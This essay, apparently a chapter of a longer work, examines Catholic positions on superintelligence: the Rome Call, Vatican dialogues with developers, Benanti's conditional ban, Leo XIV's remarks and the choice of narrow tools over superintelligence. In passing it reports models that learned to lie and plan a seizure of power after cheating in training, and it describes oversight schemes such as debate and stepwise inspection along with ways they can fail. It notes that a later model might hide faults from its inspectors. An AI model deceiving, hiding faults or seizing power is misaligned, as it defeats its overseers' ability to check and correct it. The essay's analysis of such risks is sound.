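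The record is real, but it proves less than its length suggests. It includes Catholic scientists such as Louis Pasteur, whose discoveries are little evidence of what the Church taught. Theologians mostly neglected the subject. Thomas Aquinas gave only two of the thousands of articles in his *Summa Theologiae* to the virtue of making things well. The monks could also correct their mistakes, for example by taking down a new mill if it flooded a neighbour's field.

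The technologies the Church has refused may be a better guide to superintelligence than those it has accepted. *The Vatican Is Wooing Silicon Valley*, by Samuel and McKenna, quotes Green's observation that as human beings became more powerful, the Church "has felt like it has to say no to more things". Green wanted the Church to recover its old optimism, but his observation also supports the case for refusing superintelligence. If refusals become more common as power grows, a machine more capable than everyone is a likely candidate for the next one. In his 2017 article, Green lists AI with nuclear weapons and climate change among the threats of human extinction, and wants Catholics to be "especially zealous" in limiting them. A Catholic can therefore accept Green's whole history and still reject superintelligence as one more bad technology.

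### What the Minerva Dialogues and the Rome Call committed anyone to

The Holy See's conduct seems to favour redirection, because for ten years its officials have worked with AI developers instead of campaigning against them. The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican’s Work* describes how this began. At a conference near San Francisco in 2016, executives asked a French priest, Éric Salobir, how they could contact the Vatican. One was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI. They met Vatican officials in a Dominican library in Rome, next to the church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva, and the yearly meetings that followed became known as the Minerva Dialogues. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Kevin Scott of Microsoft have attended.

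The participants meet behind closed doors, but Hoffman described one exchange to The Atlantic. He had suggested that AI, once its technical faults were fixed, might sentence criminals better than human judges. A Catholic participant asked, "Don't we as humans have a right to be judged by humans?" The question may have changed how Hoffman thought, but he had no obligation to act on it. In the same article, Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago said of the Church's role, "We don't want to impose; we only propose."

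Some of the proposals have reached the people who train the models. The National Catholic Reporter notes that Anthropic named three Catholic thinkers, including Tighe, as contributors to the document setting out the values it wants its model Claude to have. Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest trained in computer science, also advises the company. The Atlantic reports that Christopher Olah told him about models that began to lie and plan a seizure of power after researchers allowed them to cheat during training. Olah suspected that a model trained on cheating comes to behave like a bad person in general. McGuire suggested teaching Claude about mercy, because people behave better when they can hope for forgiveness, and Olah was considering it. Such advice is a very direct form of redirection, but the company is free to ignore it.

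The Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics on 28 February 2020. The Rome Call's *The call* summarises their commitment as asking for AI that serves every person and respects human dignity. They also agreed to six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Under the Rome Call, AI must not have greater profit or the gradual replacement of workers as its "sole goal", so a company can pursue both if it also has another aim. The signatories set no limit on how capable a system may become.

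Under the Call's transparency principle, AI systems "must be understandable to all", which would be very demanding if anyone enforced it. Nobody could build a superintelligence under that rule, and companies would probably have to withdraw the language models they already sell, which even their makers do not fully understand. Since Microsoft and IBM still develop such models, they must read the principle more loosely. The Call is voluntary and has no inspectors or penalties.

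The Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* describes the document as a "first step" and says that signing has costs for companies. Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook, Google and Amazon had not signed. In July 2024 religious leaders met in Hiroshima and added a text on governing generative AI, which the Holy See Press Office (2024) presented as a process needing sustained commitment from everyone involved. Microsoft's president attended, and IBM renewed its support. IBM says it is committed to human-centred AI "rather than replacing humanity". A company that took those words seriously could not set out to build humanity's successor, though it could still build a superintelligence for another purpose.

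The Holy See's willingness to talk with developers does not show that it approves of everything they might build. It has ambassadors in countries that own nuclear weapons and still calls for a total ban on those weapons. Tighe told Green that the Church should first name its "yes", for example to human dignity, which may then lead to a "no" to certain things. Salobir sounds more resigned about AI, telling The Atlantic, "You can disagree with the rain, but you will still be wet." But unlike rain, AI is made by people, many of whom Salobir has met.

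Technology companies can also influence the Church. TechCentral.ie (2026), relying on reporting by Politico, describes a meeting between Leo and executives from Google, Amazon and Meta shortly before the encyclical came out. The executives then spent several hours at the French embassy with a Vatican communications official, in a discussion guided by Salobir. The article calls such meetings a subtle form of lobbying. Cupich admitted to The Atlantic that companies might manipulate the Church, but he still preferred to stay and argue. This does not make the case for redirection false, but it is a reason to judge that case by its premises rather than by how many meetings the Vatican has held.

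### A superintelligence in public hands

Suppose every government joins an international public trust, and only the trust may build a superintelligence. It has no shareholders and no competitors. It debates its plans in public, takes as long as it needs, and lets everyone use the result free of charge. Such a trust would remove the features of the AI industry that the popes criticise.

Without a profit motive, nobody would design the system to hold people's attention or advertise it to employers as a way to cut staff. But a public body can also put efficiency above everything else. Soviet planners had no shareholders, yet they diverted so much river water to cotton fields that most of the Aral Sea dried up. The trust would need leaders willing to cancel the project if it harmed the people it was meant to serve.

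Without rivals, the trust could spend ten years testing each model before training the next. But a single secret laboratory would restart the race, so governments would have to forbid everyone else from building a superintelligence and inspect data centres to check compliance. Anyone who rejects a ban as unenforceable cannot consistently propose the trust, which depends on the same ban with one exception.

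Open debate would largely answer Leo's complaint that a few people decide what AI is aligned with. But billions of people cannot write instructions together, so their delegates would do it, and every vote would have losers. Someone who loses a vote about a road can usually live with the result, but she has a much stronger complaint if the majority exposes her to a risk of death that she voted against. Democracies do impose such risks, for instance when they build nuclear power stations, but engineers can estimate those dangers and keep them small.

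Free access would address a worry that Tighe described to The Irish Times. After watching a presentation on how AI could improve diagnosis and treatment, he thought that in an unequal healthcare system it would be "great for some" and make the inequality worse. But the trust could not give everyone a copy of the system, because terrorists would get copies too. It would have to keep the system and answer people's requests, refusing some of them. Its officials would then hold more power than any company director does now, and somebody would have to restrain them.

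The trust might also repeat the uniformity of Babel, even if it let communities adapt the system to their own laws and customs. If one system advised every government, they might all make the same mistake at once. Francis told the participants in the Minerva Dialogues a story in which Babel's builders wept whenever a brick fell but said nothing when a worker did. The trust's officials could similarly come to care more about their machine than about people.

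The hardest objection to remove is that the trust might not be able to control its machine, and the trust's good character does little to answer it. If the trust learned to control the machine and could keep its own officials in check, most of the remaining objections would concern particular uses it could forbid, such as letting the system sentence criminals.

Superintelligence could in principle be redirected, which counts against the claim that the popes' criticism rules it out under all conditions. But no existing institution resembles the trust, and a superintelligence that would be acceptable under the trust's control might be unacceptable under anyone else's.

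### Guiding what nobody understands

Drawing on paragraph 97 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, a critic of redirection can object that people cannot direct a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. They might choose its first goal, but they could not tell whether it was still pursuing that goal or using methods they would have allowed.

People guide experts whose work they don't understand. A patient can tell a surgeon what she hopes for, ask about the risks and refuse the operation, even if she knows little about surgery. But other surgeons can check his work, whereas a superintelligence would have no human equals to check what it does.

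The defender's answer is to design the oversight in from the beginning. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone with a pencil may need a long time to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633, but can confirm in a minute that 89 and 97 do. The trust could restrict its system to work that can be checked this way, such as mathematical proofs that a simple program verifies, or drug designs that must still pass clinical trials. But people would most want a superintelligence's help with questions that they cannot check this way, such as which economic plan to adopt, when a plan may take thirty years to fail.

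For harder questions, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two AI systems, each trained to win, argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge could reach the truth on a subject she could not have investigated alone. The method could fail if one system were more persuasive than the other, or if both shared an error that neither would point out.

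The trust could also raise the system's abilities in small steps, using each version it judged trustworthy to examine the next. But small chances of error add up. If each inspection had an independent 1 per cent chance of missing a serious fault, the chance of missing at least one over twenty steps would be about 18 per cent. A later version might also be better at hiding a fault than the earlier one was at finding it.

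These proposals show that people can, without contradiction, guide a system they don't fully understand, so the critic has not proved that redirection is impossible. But the proposals do not yet show that redirection would work on a system more capable than everyone who oversees it. Until they do, a person who believes in redirection has as good a reason as anyone else to keep the trust from starting its training run.

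### Narrow tools in place of superintelligence

Redirecting AI can also mean refusing one branch of it, superintelligence, and moving the money, chips and engineers to other branches. A government might forbid anyone to build a system that outperforms people at everything, and pay instead for AI programs that predict floods, design medicines or help teachers find out why a child cannot read.

The Church already takes this approach to stem cells, encouraging research on adult cells and forbidding the taking of cells from living embryos. Nuclear physics is another precedent. Hospitals treat cancer with radioactive material, and most countries have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. None of the theological premises counts against this kind of choice. People can honour human creativity without making everything they can, and they can share the benefits of a flood forecast with everyone.

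Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, developed a version of this position in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He locates the main danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality (skill at many kinds of task) and autonomy (the ability to act without supervision). He would refuse to build systems that are strong in all three, but would build powerful tools that are weak in at least one. AlphaFold, for example, is extremely good at its task, but it does only that task and doesn't act on its own. His approach would also allow a general assistant that answers questions on every subject, as long as a person had to approve each action it took. AI agents in 2026 already combine the three qualities to some degree, so regulators would have to draw the line close to products now on sale, and perhaps restrict some of them.

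Narrow tools can also have broad abilities when combined. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that many specialised AI services could together do everything people expect from a single superintelligent agent. He thought this would be safer, because each service would have a limited task and people could inspect the work that passed between them. But it complicates the case for refusing superintelligence, because a thousand programs that call on one another and outperform people at every task may count as one system. Regulators would have to watch the connections as well as the programs.

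Narrow tools can also do harm. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had reversed the goal of a program for designing drugs, so that it looked for poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. The program worked only on chemistry and stayed under human control. Choosing narrow tools reduces the danger that a system escapes human control, but people would still have to decide who may use each tool, for what purpose and under whose supervision, as the popes ask.

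The Vatican's documents do not propose this division between narrow tools and superintelligence, so Catholics who adopt it are drawing their own inference. The division fits the recommendation in *Antiqua et Nova* that AI should complement human intelligence. Adopting it would give up few of the benefits that supporters of redirection hope for, unless some of those benefits require a system better than people at everything, and defenders of the public trust would have to name one that does. Protection against somebody else's superintelligence, the obvious candidate, would be unnecessary if governments can stop everyone else from building one, as those defenders already assume.

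## Pause, conditional ban or permanent renunciation

Anyone who supports building narrow tools but refusing superintelligence has to say how long the refusal should last. Most people in or close to the Catholic Church who have spoken publicly about this want either a conditional prohibition or slower development.

### Paolo Benanti's "never"

Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, uses the word "never" so often in his essay for Transformer that a reader could take him to want permanent renunciation. He writes in the style of an appeal, but the essay contains an argument:

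1. Human intelligence includes wisdom, moral reasoning and a desire for truth and beauty, and a machine that processes data has none of these.
2. Only human beings have moral and legal agency, because only they are capable of duties and moral reflection.
3. A machine must therefore never hold authority over people.
4. People would give a machine such authority if they built a system they could not control, or if they handed it too many of their critical decisions.
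5. Scientists have not agreed that anyone can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public has not clearly consented to it.
6. Nobody should therefore develop superintelligence until both of these things have happened.

Benanti takes the fifth step for granted. His "never" appears in the third, where he insists that AI remain a tool and never become "a master". On building superintelligence, he says only that development must not proceed "without sufficient oversight". He is therefore asking for a conditional prohibition, which his argument would no longer support if scientists reached a consensus, the public consented and people kept control.

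His other absolute rules are that AI must never make lethal decisions, whether in war, in court or in a hospital, and that the law must never give it rights. A government could obey both rules and still own a superintelligence.

Benanti's description of superintelligence as technology designed "to surpass the faculties that define our species" need not extend the "never" to building the system. It is hard to see how anyone could design a mere tool for that purpose, but he thinks these faculties include wisdom and moral reasoning, which no machine can have and therefore none can surpass. He must therefore mean that the machine would perform better than people, and such a machine could still be a tool if people controlled it.

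The first step matters less than Benanti suggests. A commenter on the essay objected that even if people have souls and machines do not, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so the difference cannot tell us what machines will be able to do. The objection is sound, but Benanti can drop the first step, because people have reason to fear a system they cannot control even if it has no soul. The second step is more useful to him because it explains why a machine should not rule people even if it would rule them well.

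### The Statement on Superintelligence

Benanti also signed the best-known demand for a ban, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Institute has counted at least 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected.

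The Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the most prominent signatories. Hardin connects only Benanti with the Catholic Church, and the list includes no bishop. The political strategist Steve Bannon is Catholic but holds no Church office. The two pastors on the list, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, are evangelicals.

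The signatories seem to want different things. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Institute what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he evidently thinks people might reach it. The actor Stephen Fry thinks that a superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists can never truthfully agree that it is safe, and the ban would be permanent. Stuart Russell described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense".

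The American public is divided in a similar way. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports on a poll that the Institute released with the Statement. Thirty per cent of adults thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Hardin reports that 64 per cent want to wait until scientists agree, but that figure is the sum of the two groups, so it seems to count people who want permanent renunciation as supporters of a conditional ban. Transformer discloses that the Institute funds its publisher.

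A government that wanted to enact the Statement would first have to decide what its terms mean. The Statement does not specify whether scientists who work for AI companies count towards the consensus, or how many dissenters would break it. It also leaves open whether a poll could establish public buy-in or whether people would have to vote, and in which countries. The definition of superintelligence varies too. In the introduction to the Statement, superintelligence outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in Hardin's announcement it does so on "most". A system that was better than everyone at mathematics, programming and law, but bad at comforting a frightened child, might therefore be illegal only under Hardin's definition.

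The two conditions also leave out accountability. The public might vote for a safe superintelligence and then have no say in how its owners used it. Benanti's essay is stricter than the statement he signed, because he also asks for binding treaties, independent oversight, and benefits that no small elite can monopolise.

### Two appeals from Rome

The Statement's two conditions had appeared in Rome a month earlier. A Vatican foundation named after Francis's encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* helped organise the World Meeting on Human Fraternity in September 2025, where participants in a round table on AI issued an appeal called *Fraternity in the Age of AI*. They asked that nobody develop superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus about its safety and control, and clear public consent. Benanti, Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton signed the appeal, and much of Benanti's essay follows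 it closely.

The appeal has no teaching authority, because the experts who signed it spoke for themselves and neither the pope nor a department of the Curia issued it. Meeting at the Vatican brought them attention, but Catholics owe their appeal only the respect its reasons deserve.

On 23 October 2025, the day after the Institute launched its Statement, Christian and Jewish leaders signed a declaration at another meeting in Rome, hosted by the American Security Foundation, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. The leaders cited the Rome Call and Leo's wish for a "serene and informed conversation" about AI, but the article names only evangelical and Jewish signatories, no Catholics. They declared a "collective moral red line" against developing superintelligence until people agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired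 by the broader public". Although a red line usually marks a permanent ban, this one is another conditional prohibition, because it permits development once those conditions are met.

### Leo XIV on slowing down

Leo has not asked for a ban of this kind in any of his reported remarks. In *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, an article for the Jesuit magazine America, Wysocki (2026) observes that Leo was talking about a pause long before the alarm of September 2026. Leo made his best-known comments to reporters on 28 September, on the flight home from France.

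Asked what the United States and China in particular should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks, Pope Leo said people needed "to sit down and talk about" the problem, according to Associated Press' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*. He said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but added, "We can’t just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen." He wanted political leaders, AI companies and social organisations to examine together what was already happening and what might come.

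Angelus News' *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'* quotes more of his answer. He said the Vatican was promoting dialogue and study to prevent AI from ever being able to "destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation", and he was "relatively optimistic" that this could succeed. He also warned against letting power, competition and the race towards AGI dictate how AI develops.

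Leo was asking for talks. Associated Press added in its own words that his encyclical had called for a slowdown, presumably referring to the slower pace in paragraph 106. That request has no end date or conditions, so it is closer to redirecting development at a lower speed than to pausing it. But the goal he stated on the plane could require more. If the experts he wants people to take seriously became convinced that any superintelligence would destroy humanity, building one would be incompatible with his goal.

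He was a little more specific on 30 October, when he spoke to AI researchers at the Vatican. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'* quotes an English version of the speech, in which he said that people have "the responsibility to guide, change and, when necessary, reject its applications". *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026) cites paragraphs 97 and 104 of his encyclical at this point. An application is a use of AI, such as a border control database, so his sentence does not clearly cover a decision never to develop a kind of system. Arab News reports that he repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and mentions no call for a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute had helped to organise the meeting, so he had an obvious opportunity to endorse its Statement.

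In November he returned to the subject of work. According to Aaj Tak's Hindi report *AI और बेकाबू ऑटोमेशन से नौकरियों को खतरा*, he warned in posts on X that AI and unregulated automation could endanger countless jobs. He asked that technology always remain subject to ethics, but did not ask anyone to stop developing it.

### The companies' calls for a slower pace

Some developers were using similar language by then. The Future of Life Institute noted in June 2026 that Anthropic had warned about AI systems that improve themselves and was considering a pause. In September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's head,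 Sam Altman, promised to do the same. According to the Associated Press, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

The companies that called for a slowdown wanted safety measures to catch up with the technology, according to the Associated Press. This is a mild form of pause, since it would slow the work rather than stop it, and the word "pacing" suggests that the developers still expect to reach their goal. Leo has different reasons for wanting a slower pace. If adequate safeguards were ready in eight months, the companies would no longer have a reason to slow down, but Leo would still want to know who controlled the systems and whether schools, courts and families had had time to adapt.

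A slowdown could make people safer whatever its supporters' motives, so the proposal should not be rejected just because a leading company may want to keep its lead. That possible motive is still a good reason to let outsiders decide when the slowdown should end. On 24 September the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls for pacing but said that the situation's urgency required "practical solutions".

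### Who appeals to the technocratic paradigm

Benanti does not mention the technocratic paradigm in his essay, though he comes close when he criticises a race that puts technological supremacy above human freedom. The Statement gives no philosophical reason. The Christian and Jewish leaders complain of "efficiency focused AI systems" that miss crucial nuances, but their red line depends on safety, control and consent. Leo uses the term "technocratic paradigm" in his encyclical, but not in the remarks reporters quoted from the plane.

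Scott Hurd, writing in the National Catholic Reporter, relies on it most. He calls himself an "AI doomer" and considers generative AI an existential threat. In the first part of his essay, Hurd argues that climate change and AI are similar dangers because a few people and multinational companies hold the power in both cases, and he connects this with the technocratic paradigm. He then quotes Francis's hope that people can resist it together. He wants AI's risks "managed" and does not demand a ban. He supports restraints on the industry, global rules and public pressure, which are all forms of redirection.

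The people who ask for a ban argue from control and consent, and their case does not depend on *Laudato Si'*, whereas Hurd argues from the encyclical but does not ask for a ban. The two arguments could be combined, as Jones tried to do in Compact when he objected to the aim of building superintelligence, but a Catholic who does this cannot claim that Benanti or Leo already has.

### What refusal would ask of an engineer

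Leo writes about researchers' cooperation in paragraph 209 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. Catholic moral theologians have long distinguished two kinds of cooperation in another person's wrongdoing. Formal cooperation, in which a person shares the wrongdoer's aim, is always wrong. Material cooperation, in which she contributes to the act without sharing that aim, may be acceptable if her contribution is remote enough and she has a serious enough reason for it.

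Suppose that building superintelligence is wrong under present conditions, and that some Catholics work for a company trying to build it. One designs the training run and wants it to succeed. If she knows what the run is for, she is cooperating formally. Another maintains the payroll system. It would be harsh to tell him to resign, because his contribution to everything the company does, good or bad, is small and easily replaced, and he may have a family to support.

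The third is a safety researcher who tests whether people can control the company's models. Her case is the hardest, and it depends on which kind of refusal is right. Under a conditional prohibition, somebody has to do her work, because scientists can't reach a consensus about control unless they study it. Under permanent renunciation, her results could never make the project acceptable, though they might still help people control the weaker systems they already have. Either way, the company may use her good name to reassure the public while it carries on. She should ask whether the company has ever changed its plans because of her findings.

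Whatever she decides about her job, she should not help hide a bad result. Leo wants people to challenge decisions about developing AI, which they cannot do if the staff who know about the danger keep quiet.

### AI shares and fossil-fuel shares

Hurd, in *Hope for an AI doomer*, suggests that some people might refuse to own shares in irresponsible AI developers, as others have sold their shares in fossil-fuel companies. He admits this would be expensive, because technology shares have done so well. He also accepts that people might stay invested and use their power as shareholders to press for change. Catholic investors already do both with other companies. In 2022 the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences published *Mensuram Bonam*, guidance for Catholic investors that covers excluding some companies and engaging with others.

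The comparison with fossil fuels is imperfect. A coal company does harm by selling its ordinary product, so its investors profit from that harm. A large technology company may sell office software, rent computers to hospitals and fund a laboratory that hopes to build superintelligence. A shareholder who objects only to the laboratory cannot sell just that part of the company. As a customer, Hurd has the same problem. He refuses to use ChatGPT because OpenAI trained it on copyrighted work without permission and because of the conditions Kenyan workers endured. But Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI, and he cannot do his job without Microsoft's programs.

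Selling shares also takes no money from the company, because another investor buys them. It may still damage a project's reputation, as campaigners against fossil fuels have hoped. Shareholder pressure is unlikely to work where the founders control most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Giving new money to a laboratory for a superintelligence project differs from owning a little of every large company through a pension fund, because the laboratory can use the new money to buy chips. A Catholic who thinks the project is wrong should refuse to fund it directly, even if she reasonably decides not to change her pension.

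### What a legislator could vote for

In August 2026 Leo told a group of Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination (Gioino 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, Fortune). A legislator who agreed with him might want a permanent ban on superintelligence but find that her parliament would pass only a one-year pause.

John Paul II discussed a comparable problem in his 1995 encyclical *Evangelium Vitae*. He wrote that a legislator who cannot repeal a law permitting abortion may vote for a proposal that limits the harm, provided everyone knows he opposes abortion. The legislator is not endorsing what remains legal. By the same reasoning, the opponent of superintelligence may vote for the pause if she makes clear that she does not approve of what companies will be allowed to do when it ends.

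A legislator who prefers a conditional ban has more to draft because she must settle the questions that the Statement leaves open. She might require a licence for any training run above a set amount of computing power, which inspectors can estimate, and leave the decision to a body whose members have no financial interest in the result. Some harmless runs would need a licence, and Parliament would have to revise the threshold regularly because engineers might find ways to build a dangerous system with less computing power.

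### What binds a Catholic in conscience

No Catholic has to obey Benanti's essay, the Statement or either of the appeals from Rome. Leo's comments to reporters deserve attention because he is the pope, but he was giving his opinion of the experts' concerns, not laying down a rule. His encyclical carries far more weight, but it leaves many practical questions open. In a passage that 24 Chasa quotes, he writes, as Francis had in *Laudato Si'*, that the Church claims no definitive opinion on very concrete questions. Whether to pause a training run for a year is surely such a question. Catholics should accept the principle that people must not hand lethal decisions to machines, but they may disagree about the pause, which is a prudential judgment.

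The Church's handling of nuclear weapons suggests how this might work. In 1981 Leroy Matthiesen, the bishop of Amarillo in Texas, urged workers at the nearby Pantex plant, which assembled American nuclear warheads, to consider resigning and finding peaceful work. Two years later the bishops of the United States addressed Catholics in the defence industry in a joint letter, *The Challenge of Peace*. Although the bishops had condemned some uses of nuclear weapons outright, they expected people to reach different judgments of conscience. They promised the Catholic community's support to those who left and guidance to those who stayed.

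But Catholics can have a duty that no bishop has imposed on them. According to the Catechism, a person must always obey the certain judgment of his or her conscience, and must also inform that conscience. An engineer who has studied the evidence, listened to colleagues who disagree, and become certain that her project gravely endangers other people therefore has to stop working on it, even if the pope never mentions superintelligence. If she is only uneasy, she does not yet have to stop, but she does have to find out more, and she should not investigate less thoroughly to protect her salary.
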